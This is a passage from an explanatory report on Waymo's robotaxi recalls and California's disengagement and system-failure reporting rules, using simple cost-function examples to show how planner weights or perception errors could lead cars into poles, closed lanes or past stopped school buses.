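### How a damage score could affect the car's path

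Waymo hasn't published how its planner used the score, so any account of this is inference. One possibility is that the score fed into a cost term. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) combines the probability of a collision with its severity, and recommends this kind of estimate for motion planning. In its simplest form, the cost of a possible collision would be

$$C_{\text{collision}} = w\,P\,D$$

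where $P$ is the probability of hitting the object, $D$ is its damage score and $w$ is a weight. Suppose the weight is 10, the path is certain to touch the object, and pulling over somewhere else adds 3 to the cost. With a damage score of 0.9, hitting the pole costs 9, so the car pulls over somewhere else. With a score of 0.2, hitting it costs only 2, and the car drives into the pole. Engineers could prevent this by raising the weight above 15, but the car would then also avoid a plastic bag with a correct score of 0.2.

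The score may also have worked as a threshold, so that the planner ignored any object scoring below a fixed limit. *Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues, 2018), a Waymo patent application, describes something similar. A learned classifier estimates whether the car can drive over an object without damage, and the software compares the classifier's confidence with a threshold. If the object counts as drivable, the car keeps to its planned path. The aim is to stop cars from braking or swerving for paper, leaves and plastic bags. Uber had introduced its one-second delay for much the same reason.

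The application, which Waymo filed in 2016, fits the recall only partly. In one version, the software first filters out tall objects, because a car should never drive over something that reaches its bumper. A utility pole would then never have reached the classifier. Waymo's 2024 software may have lacked this step or misjudged the pole's height, or its damage score may have worked differently. Companies also patent many ideas they never use.

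Either a cost term or a threshold could cause the same crash. Only someone with the car's log could tell which one caused it, by checking whether the planner had calculated a cost for hitting the pole.

### Who or what set the score

Some press coverage could easily leave readers picturing a table of objects in which an engineer had entered too low a damage score for "telephone pole". DeMattia (2024), in *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis to Give Telephone Poles a Higher 'Damage Score'*, wrote that the cars apparently didn't treat poles as enough of a threat to avoid them. ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* doesn't mention the score, and NHTSA (2024) summarised the defect only as a possible failure to avoid a pole or similar object.

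According to Waymo's filing, the perception system assigned the score. The list of conditions also makes a fixed table less likely. If the software had given every pole the same low score, the second condition would have held for all of them, and Waymo would have had little reason to list it. The score more likely varied from one object to the next, as a trained classifier's output would. But a hand-written formula based on an object's measured width or height would also vary, and Waymo does not say which it used. The field for the defect's cause reads "NR" (not reported), as it did in Cruise's bus recall.

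If the damage scores were listed in a table, anyone with access to it could have spotted the low number for poles before the crash, and an engineer could have corrected it in a minute. A learned score has no such entry to check. The error would then be like the one in the parked car example, where the perception system estimates closeness as 0.2 instead of 0.4. The cost function may be reasonable, and reading it won't reveal the error.

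DeMattia joked about wanting to see which other objects had low damage scores, which is a good audit question. Waymo could answer it by printing the list if the scores were stored in a table, but if they were learned, it would have to test the software on many objects from different angles and in different light.

### The repair

Waymo repaired both the software and the map, and every affected car had both updates 16 days after the crash:

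| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May | The crash, and the start of the period in which Waymo produced map updates |
| 22 May | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins to oversee the analysis and the two repairs |
| 29 May | Waymo starts installing the new software |
| 3 June | All affected cars have the new software |
| 5 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides that the fault warrants a report to NHTSA |
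| 6 June | All affected cars have the new map |
| 10 June | Waymo files the report |

It helped that Waymo owned all the cars. Wessling reports that engineers installed the update at the depot to which the cars regularly return.

The map update adds the missing edge, which removes the first condition. The software update should make the car respond better even where the map is wrong. Using both is sensible, but an outsider can't tell whether the new software alone would stop a car from hitting a pole that the mapmakers had missed.

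It isn't clear that Waymo raised the score. DeMattia and Wessling describe the update as correcting it, but Waymo says in the filing only that the software improves the response to poles and similar permanent objects. Engineers might have retrained the part that produces the score, made the planner more cautious about objects with low scores, or added a separate rule for poles, which would leave the scoring fault in place for everything else.

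Waymo calls the software update "fully-validated" but does not describe the tests. The filing also does not give the score the pole received, the score it should have received, or the number of other places where the map lacked an edge.

### What NHTSA asked

NHTSA was in a better position to find out because it had opened an investigation into Waymo on 13 May, eight days before the crash, after 22 reports of collisions and other unexpected behaviour. Its *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), sent two days after the crash, added the pole to the list of incidents and cited a YouTube video as the source.

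The agency asked Waymo to explain the decision-making behind each incident and to provide video alongside the car's planned paths and the predicted movements of other road users. Where this didn't fully explain what the car had done, Waymo had to add views of whatever in perception or planning had influenced the decision. The regulator was asking for something close to the step-by-step check Bagnell describes.

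On 11 June, the day after Waymo filed its recall report, NHTSA sent the company *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), which asked for the causes and failure mechanisms of each type of behaviour and a detailed description of every related design change since March 2020. A full answer would have supplied much of what the recall report left out.

The public may never see those answers. A company can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential and submit a redacted version for the public. The public copy of Waymo's reply to a later investigation, about school zones, shows the agency's questions, but the answers appear to be redacted. Waymo and NHTSA may therefore have a good answer to the first audit question, but outside researchers still have only the four conditions.

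### What is public about Waymo's planner

Waymo has since described its software in general terms in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). By the company's account, one part of a large learned model combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another part, a vision-language model, interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories for the car. Smaller networks that learn from the large ones run on board.

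The component that proposes trajectories is therefore learned. Waymo trains it partly by reinforcement learning in a simulator but doesn't list the rewards and penalties it uses, so nobody outside the company can apply the preference test that Knox and colleagues used on research papers.

Besides its internal numerical representations, the model outputs objects and road features in a structured form that other software can check. A separate validation layer then verifies the trajectories. Gravell presumed in *Waymo AI*, a personal write-up of the post, that this layer was not learned, but Waymo calls it "AI-based" in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The layer checks every proposed trajectory against hard physical constraints and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning. The limits may be explicit, with a learned component helping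 to judge whether a trajectory breaks them. Waymo has published neither the limits nor the method.

Waymo presents the layer as its answer to the black-box problem of pure end-to-end systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads its onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that such systems had not met the company's safety bar at its operating scale. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with its long head start.

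Waymo's argument resembles Aurora's. It claims only that software can check the car's plans before the car acts on them, not that people can read the priorities behind them. Waymo gives no example of a real fault that the checking layer caught, and neither post mentions a cost weight or a damage score.

Waymo describes the validation layer as independent, but also says that the decoder that generates trajectories produces signals for validating them. The pole crash suggests a way to test the layer's independence. If the layer relied on the same low damage score as the planner, it could approve a path straight into the pole. An auditor would want to know what the layer does when the decoder's signals are wrong. Waymo's posts date from at least 18 months after the crash, so the car in Phoenix may have had a different design.

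Much of Waymo's public safety case rests on results instead. In the 2025 post, the company reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That is much better evidence about overall risk than a recall over an 8 mph collision, but it can't show whether engineers understood why the car hit the pole. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that when the company decides whether to release software, internal bodies, including the Safety Board, judge whether the remaining risk meets preset targets.

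### Gates and chains

Eleven months after the pole recall, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because its cars had hit gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) gives a very different timetable:

| | Poles | Gates and chains |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions counted in the report | 1 | 16 |
| Earliest collision | 21 May 2024 | 4 December 2022 |
| Repaired software first released | 29 May 2024 | 7 November 2024 |
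| All affected cars repaired | 6 June 2024 | 26 December 2024 |
| Report filed | 10 June 2024 | 12 May 2025 |

None of the 16 collisions injured anyone. Waymo finished the repair just over two years after the earliest collision and filed the report four and a half months later. The company says it had already identified the problem through its own safety processes and was working on software updates when NHTSA opened its investigation.

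The description of the defect is also much vaguer than the one in the pole report, which gives four conditions. Waymo attributes the collisions to the way its software detected the barriers or the way it responded to them, so the fault could be in perception or planning. The report doesn't separate the 16 collisions by type of fault, and the cause is again listed as "NR".

The second recall covers all software before the release of 7 November 2024, including the version Waymo installed in May and June to deal with poles. The first repair therefore did not solve the problem with gates and chains. In the same month as the pole crash, a Waymo car hit a chain at the entrance to a university car park in Tempe, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Waymo was evidently handling the two problems separately.

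There may have been a good reason for that. Half of the pole repair was a road edge added to the map, which works for an object that never moves. A gate opens and closes, so a permanent road edge would block the car even when the gate was open. A chain is also thin, which could make it harder to detect.

Even so, the two recalls could share a cause. A low damage score would fit the phrase "how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection", and a classifier that scored a wooden pole too low might well do the same for a chain. NHTSA grouped the incidents as contact with stationary objects and wrote that several involved "clearly visible objects" that a competent driver would avoid. If the score was the common fault, Waymo fixed it for poles in 16 days but left it in place for barriers until the end of the year. The public documents are equally consistent with a shared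 fault and with two unrelated ones.

It is also uncertain whether the second repair worked. Waymo says the November release "significantly reduced" the likelihood of hitting barriers, not that it prevented such collisions. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, when only some cars had the new software. The report doesn't specify which version that car was running, although Waymo would know.

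NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025 without further action. Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that the agency cited the two recalls and its own data analysis. By then it had found 109 crashes, one with an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Waymo's later recalls include one for cars that drove into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

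## Waymo's 2025 and 2026 recalls: wrong priorities and repairs that did not hold

Waymo filed at least five more recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. In two of them, the company at least partly blames its software's priorities, which is as close as any filing discussed so far comes to describing a bad trade-off between costs. These two recalls are also the best test of the third audit question, whether the repair held. In both cases, Waymo's cars did much the same thing again after the fleet received the new software.

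### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into active construction.

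Waymo describes the defect as "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failing to recognize" the zone. Because of the "and/or", an auditor can't tell from this description which fault occurred, or whether both did. That is the first thing an audit needs to establish, because the two faults are in different parts of the system and need different repairs.

For example, suppose there is a hazard in the car's lane, and staying there has a cost of 6. Moving into a coned-off lane has a cost of $wq$, where $w$ is the weight on entering a closed lane and $q$ is the perception system's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed.

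| Fault | $w$ | $q$ | Cost of entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong priority | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Missed detection | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Some of each | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |

The car enters the closed lane in every row. In the first row, the software has recognised the closure but the weight is too low, so engineers can raise it above 6. In the second, they would have to raise it above 60, which would also make the car avoid an open lane because of a stray cone that correctly scored 0.1. In the third, either doubling the weight or improving the estimate to 0.9 would keep the car out, so the failure can't be attributed to just one of them.

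"Prioritizing" may refer to a ranking of rules, as in the rulebooks proposal, rather than a weight, in which case the repair might be to swap two rules. It could also describe the behavior of the learned model Waymo uses to propose trajectories, and then there would be no number or ranking to correct.

Waymo doesn't identify the "other freeway hazards" either, so an outsider can't judge how bad the priority was. It could be right to swerve into an empty coned-off lane to avoid a stopped lorry, but not to avoid a plastic bag.

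Waymo attributes the six Phoenix events only to a failure to recognise the signs, but gives both that failure and wrong priorities as explanations for the seven in the Bay Area. Some of those seven cars may have had one fault and some the other. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported that cars had failed to recognise the zones in all 13 cases, and later that the Bay Area cars had the wrong priorities. Waymo's wording is consistent with both statements but doesn't confirm either.

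### The June repair

After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations to improve how its cars handled closures. Those changes did not prevent the seven entries in May. The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could find and fix the root causes.

In the 17 June version of the recall report, Waymo promised additional operational protocols and software that would help its cars avoid construction zones and detect when they were inside one. According to the more specific 2 July version, the new software recognises the zones better, gives them a more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in the zones and how it identifies planned zones in advance, and it let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered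 one.

Changing both detection and priorities makes sense if both were at fault, or if Waymo wasn't sure which was. Slowing down helps in either case because it limits the harm when the other two fail. But like Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, a repair that changes so much at once is poor evidence about the original cause.

Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. It had made identifying root causes a condition for lifting the restrictions, so it presumably knew more by July than in May. Yet the July version keeps the "and/or", and the field for the cause is blank.

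### Eleven more entries

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the November recall report, in which Waymo says it updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding back traffic.

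California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Rivers reports that a spokesman called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide, and on 19 November it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet.

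| Waymo's repair | Next entries listed in its recalls |
|---|---|
| Operational changes after the April events | Seven on 18 May |
| New software and operational changes, 16 to 29 June | Eight between 1 October and 6 November |
| New software, 6 November | Three on 9 November |
| No freeway driving, from mid-November | |

Any fifth-generation Waymo cars involved in the autumn very probably had the June repair. Waymo reported that every car capable of driverless operation had received it by 29 June, and that newly produced cars receive the latest release. The November recall also covers the sixth generation, which the June recall did not, and the published accounts don't break down the 11 entries by generation.

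Waymo formally treated the autumn entries as a separate defect by giving them their own recall. In its statement, which Wilkins reproduces, Waymo calls the November recalls "standard steps" and doesn't mention the June repair. The DMV does connect the entries by calling them "recurring", but only on the basis of what the cars did.

The stated cause may also have changed. Wilkins quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The article attributes the quote to the DMV but links to the federal recall report. If the words are Waymo's, the company now blames both recognition and avoidance, and no longer mentions other hazards.

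Judging by the cars' behaviour, the June repair did not hold. In May and again in November, cars drove past cones into lanes that workers had closed. Outsiders can't tell whether the same fault returned, because they never learned what the first fault was. The weight might still have been too low, or the cars might have failed to recognise a different arrangement of cones. A later release could also have undone part of the repair, which would explain why the recalls list no entries between late June and October.

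Waymo was still working on a final remedy in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other recall from 19 November concerned police directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November. The case resembles Cruise's bus crash, which also began when part of the scene disappeared from view.

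### How a courtesy to buses became a fault

Waymo explained an earlier fault, with school buses, much more clearly. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, sets out a sequence that anyone can follow:

1. The car stops, or starts to stop, for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. While the car is yielding, the software determines that it may be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
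3. Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up such vehicles, so the car drives on while the lights are still flashing or the arm is still out.

The features that keep Waymo's cars out of the way of buses had existed for some time without causing this problem. The problem began with a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and as a result the software sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the way.

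A fault like this can go unnoticed in a cost function. Suppose the planner assigns driving past the bus a cost of 5, and waiting a cost of 8 times the estimated probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. At a probability of 0.3, the cost of waiting is 2.4, so the car stays where it is. If a new prediction method raises the estimate to 0.8, the cost of waiting rises to 6.4 and the car goes. The weights are the same, so someone who compared the two versions of the planner would find no difference. Waymo hasn't published the real calculation, which may have been a fixed rule or part of a learned model.

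Someone who read the priorities carefully before August could still have seen the conflict between a car's two duties towards a school bus, to keep out of its way and to stay put while children get on or off. A reviewer could have asked which takes priority. Predicting that the conflict would start to matter in September would have required testing the new release. A stopped school bus with flashing lights is common enough to include in such a test, and the first known event came on 22 September, about a week after the release had spread through the fleet.

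Waymo found that first event through its own monitoring. Its engineers identified the mechanism in October, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing stopped school buses. On 30 October the company decided to send a correction ahead of the normal release schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations, the last on 14 November, and to no collisions.

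The new software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying still for a school bus. In the invented example, this would be like raising the cost of driving past the bus above 8, so that the car waits even if the software predicts with 100% probability that it is blocking something. This repair is sturdier than correcting the predictions because it still works when the next prediction is wrong, but only if the car recognises the lights or the stop arm.

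### School bus incidents after the repair

On 24 November 2025, a week after the update was complete, Tanya Topka of NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had a suitable fix. Her email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), mentions a letter in which the Austin school district counted 19 illegal school bus passes and asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo declined, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB has since opened an investigation into school bus incidents in Austin, including events on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after every affected car had the update.

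On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency uses a recall query to examine whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. It can then demand a new or wider recall, but opening a query isn't a finding that the repair failed. In its opening document, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says "a majority" of those it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The agency will also try to determine what caused the later ones.

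The published counts don't fit together:

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations it linked to the fault, September to November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin school district | Violations | 19 |
| Atlanta public schools | Violations | 6 |
| NHTSA | Citations from the Austin district | 8 |
| NHTSA | All incidents | Confidential |

Without the total, "a majority" could describe either a large improvement or none. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and NHTSA opened the query about 50 weeks after that. If the incidents split almost evenly between the two periods, the weekly rate fell by about 80 per cent. If nine in ten came after the repair, the rate rose by about 60 per cent. These figures ignore school holidays, changes in the number of cars on the road and any incidents from before mid-September, but anyone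 with NHTSA's dates and totals could allow for those.

The later incidents may also have had another cause. Waymo's recall covers cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus and then moved off too soon, but a car that never detected the stop arm would commit the same traffic offence. Waymo may therefore have fully repaired the fault it described without solving the problem the school districts complained about, much as removing Tesla's rolling-stop function did not guarantee that its cars would stop. The November 2025 release included other improvements around school buses, which suggests that Waymo knew of other weaknesses.

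Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If so, later changes may have fixed what the November 2025 update did not. But an offence leads to a citation only if someone notices and pursues it, so the absence of citations is weaker evidence than a count of how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus and how often they waited. Waymo could probably get this count from its logs.

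### A recall without a final repair

Waymo clearly described the fault behind its flooding recall before it had a final repair. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The incident happened in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026).

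*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, lacks the freeway report's ambiguity because the car detected the water. The fault was in how it responded, though the software may still have misjudged the depth. Waymo says the defect occurs only on faster roads. This may be because the software weighed the water against the danger of stopping in fast traffic, but the company doesn't say so.

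On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. An outsider can easily understand the restriction on where cars drive, and it works as long as Waymo can predict where the water will be. But like the ban on freeway driving, it leaves the faulty response in the software.

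### Waymo's crash record

Waymo defends its software mainly by citing its crash record. The company says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers, and when it announced the school bus recall, it said they had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Transport Topics reports no collisions or injuries from the 13 freeway events in the spring, and Waymo reports none from the 11 in the autumn. NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but nobody has connected that crash with the recalls.

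This defence is serious because the main reason to audit a planner is to prevent injuries. If Waymo's figures are right, replacing an average human driver with one of its cars prevents most serious crashes, even with these faults. Before deciding on the school bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, a sensible comparison for judging the added risk.

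But a low crash rate doesn't show that anyone can explain or repair a particular fault. The rate is an average over every mile, and most miles contain no closed lanes or stopped school buses. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone very slightly lowers the rate, because it adds miles but no crashes. Regulators would not have learned from the crash rate that the freeway repairs had failed.

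The absence of injuries on freeways is also weak evidence of safety. If each entry into a closed lane has the same independent probability $p$ of causing a collision, the chance of seeing none in 24 entries is $(1-p)^{24}$, which is still 5 per cent when $p$ is about 0.12. The record is therefore compatible with anything from almost no risk to roughly one collision in every eight or nine entries. Several cars entered on the same day, perhaps at the same place, so the 24 entries probably provide less information than 24 independent ones would.

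How easy a planner is to read does not determine how safe it is. Uber's emergency rules were easy to read, and its car killed someone. A learned planner that nobody can interpret might have an excellent safety record for years, but that record would cover many software versions, and a new release can introduce a fault that earlier versions did not have, as Waymo's did in August 2025.

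## California's disengagement reports: what companies said about planner faults

A recall usually comes after a fault has reached a whole fleet. During testing, a driver can take over before a bad decision causes harm, and under rules dating from 2014, California's DMV required companies to report these takeovers each year. The disengagement reports could therefore have been a public record of ordinary planner faults, most of which never lead to a crash.

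### What companies had to report

In cars with a test driver, the old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered disengagements that occurred when the technology detected a failure or when safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. For each one, the company reported the type of road, whether a driver was on board, who or what had switched off the automated mode, and the facts that caused the disengagement.

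The rule's examples of such facts included weather, road surface, traffic, construction, emergencies and collisions, but no faults in the car's software. A company could describe a planning error, but nothing in the rule prompted it to name the module at fault, let alone a threshold or a cost weight.

The definition also excluded many of the moments when a badly chosen weight would show. In its *Disengagement Report* (2016), Waymo explains that its cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year and that it considered the vast majority of these events routine. Drivers sometimes took over to make the ride more comfortable or to smooth the flow of traffic, which cost terms for jerk and delay are supposed to do. Waymo did not have to report these takeovers, even though a jerk weight that is too low will give passengers a rough ride long before the car becomes dangerous.

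### Waymo's 124 entries

Waymo reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles of automated driving between December 2015 and November 2016. It described each one with a stock phrase, such as "Disengage for unwanted maneuver of the vehicle":

| Waymo's label | Entries | What the label identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Software discrepancy | 51 | The software, but no module |
| Unwanted maneuver | 30 | The car's behaviour |
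| Perception discrepancy | 20 | A module |
| Recklessly behaving road user | 10 | Someone else's behaviour |
| Incorrect behavior prediction | 6 | A module |
| Construction, emergency vehicles, debris or weather | 7 | The surroundings |

Only 26 of the 124 entries mention a module, and none mentions a cost term or a threshold. There is no label for planning. The closest is "unwanted maneuver", which could mean that the car swerved, braked too late or pulled out in front of someone.

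The largest category, "software discrepancy", is no more helpful. Many of its entries were handovers triggered by the car's checks on itself, which looked for problems such as lost communication between the main and backup systems, or odd readings from the sensors that measure the car's position and acceleration. Such a handover may have nothing to do with the planner's choice of trajectory.

Waymo's headline figure was a 75 per cent fall in its disengagement rate in one year. Splitting the rate by who or what initiated the disengagement gives a different impression:

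| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Previous period | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| The car detected a failure | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Safe operation required the driver to take over | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| All | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer disengagements triggered by the car's self-checks. Driver takeovers, where a bad planning decision would most likely show up, fell by only 19 per cent. Waymo set the thresholds for the self-checks, so loosening them would have lowered the disengagement rate without improving the driving, though nothing in the filing suggests this happened.

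Waymo's engineers had far more information than the stock phrases in the public report. The car recorded the circumstances of every driver takeover, and a simulator predicted what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. The engineers could also run thousands of variations in speed, timing and angle. They may well have been able to locate many of the faults, but the report did not explain how any of them occurred.

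Companies could have explained faults clearly while meeting the requirement to use plain language. Waymo's later recall report on school buses explains in ordinary words how a change in prediction led its cars to set off too early. One such sentence per entry would have made the disengagement reports much more useful.

### One fault, several labels

Companies also had a lot of freedom in choosing a label. Suppose the operator in Uber's Tempe crash had been watching the road and braked in time. Using Waymo's labels, Uber could have recorded a perception discrepancy, because the software kept changing its classification of the woman. It could also have recorded an incorrect prediction, because the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane, or an unwanted manoeuvre, because the car didn't slow down for her. Uber could have used any of these labels accurately without mentioning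 the rule that discarded her tracking history or the one-second delay before braking.

A test driver who sees the car pass too close to a parked one can't tell whether a cost weight or a measurement was wrong. Unless someone works that out from the log, the report entry can describe only the manoeuvre.

This limits what researchers can learn by sorting the entries. The best-known early analysis, *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* by Banerjee and co-authors (2018), covered 5,328 disengagements reported by 12 companies. The researchers used a dictionary of phrases to match the companies' descriptions to types of fault, and attributed about 44 per cent to perception and about 20 per cent to decisions and control, which includes planning.

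These percentages depend on the companies' wording at least as much as on their software. If a company switched from "unwanted maneuver" to "perception discrepancy" for the same events, its share of planning faults could fall even if its cars didn't change. The 20 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often planners failed, and it can't show how many of those failures involved a cost function.

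### Comparing companies

The number of disengagements also depended on each company's practice. In the first round of reports, Bosch listed 625 disengagements in 942 miles, according to ITS International's *Autonomous car data released* (2016). Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, listed 341 in 424,331 miles. Bosch's rate was more than 800 times as high, a gap so large that it probably reflects differences in testing and counting as well as in software.

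*What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*, published by Consumer Watchdog, gives several reasons to read the reports with caution. Some companies test mostly in simulation or in other states, and engineers may disengage on purpose to check a system. The definition of a disengagement was also loose enough that one company could report an event while another omitted an almost identical one, so readers were "essentially at the mercy of what companies choose to report".

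People compared the companies, although the California DMV warned when it released the 2025 data that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that the delivery and robotaxi developer Nuro recorded 244 disengagements in 2025, up from 103 the year before, and called the data a poor sign for a planned robotaxi service. Nuro averaged one disengagement every 646 miles in 2025. That might be due to weak software, difficult streets or cautious test drivers, and there is no way to tell which from the rate alone.

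The DMV's stated purpose for the reports was more modest, to give some insight into each company's testing. That makes the short entries reasonably defensible, since a regulator can use them to see how much a company tests, where, and how often drivers need to step in, without diagnosing the software.

Treating the count as a score could also make testing more dangerous, because a company that wanted a better ranking could tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Waymo told the DMV that it was not trying to minimise disengagements and that its drivers took over whenever they had doubts. Explaining the cause of each disengagement, however, would not give drivers any reason to hesitate.

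### The reports that replaced them

California's new rules took effect on 28 April 2026 and abolished disengagement reports, so the set published in February 2026 is probably the last. It covered testing up to November 2025.

The California DMV accepted the industry's argument that drivers often disengage for routine reasons that have little to do with safety. It described the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine and precautionary ones. But the old rule was narrower. Waymo's 2016 filing quotes the DMV explaining that it had worded the definition to exclude "each common or routine disengagement". The DMV had a better case for saying that companies applied the definition inconsistently.

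Instead of disengagements, companies must now report what the rules call a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines this as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably performing its share of the driving. During testing, a company reports such a failure only if the test driver took over in response.

It is unclear whether the new definition covers bad planning decisions. When a cost weight is wrong, the software still runs as written, so a company could reasonably argue that nothing has malfunctioned. Tesla's rolling stop and Uber's braking delay both worked as designed. But the rules count manoeuvre planning as part of driving, so a planner that regularly produces dangerous plans arguably isn't performing the driving task reliably. The old rule required companies to report any takeover needed for safety,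 whether or not they thought the software had malfunctioned, so the new definition could capture fewer planner faults.

The new rule is stricter in one respect, because companies must report a system failure even if a simulation predicts that it would have been harmless.

The new form is unlikely to identify the fault any better. The regulation calls for the "type of software issue" and a plain-language description, but the California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* has a single column for causes, which companies fill in with codes from 1 to 9. Code 1 is "Software issue", with no separate codes for perception, prediction and planning. The template's notes also call for a description, so some companies may add one. If they enter only the code, the form will be less informative than Waymo's stock phrases, because four of Waymo's labels, which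 account for 107 of its 124 entries in 2016, would all be coded as 1.

Many driverless cars won't appear in this data at all. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out who files what:

| | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployed driverless service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | No | No |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |
| Immobilised vehicles | No | Monthly | Quarterly |
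| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. When a vehicle is immobilised, the company must report how long it was stuck, how someone moved it and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, but not why it stopped. Since July, police officers have been able to issue a notice when an automated car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. Such a notice could record that a car drove past a stopped school bus, but the DMV would have to ask the company why it did so.

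### What hard braking can reveal

The braking reports may be the most useful of the new data for studying planners, because they include some of the planner's inputs as well as what the car did. Companies must report when a car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Each report lists the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance, the closing speed and the highest braking rate.

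These figures allow a rough check. If the object keeps a constant speed, the steady braking rate needed to avoid it is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

where $v$ is the closing speed and $d$ the distance. Suppose a car is closing at 12 m/s on an object 48 metres ahead. It needs to brake at only 1.5 m/s², so a recorded rate of 6 m/s² suggests an overreaction, unless the object was itself slowing down. If the object is 12 metres ahead, the car really does need 6 m/s², and the question is why it didn't brake earlier. Perception may have detected the object late, or the planner may have waited too long. The report doesn't separate these, but it does tell an investigator which events to look into. It also has an entry for "no recognized object", which should help to identify cars that brake for nothing.

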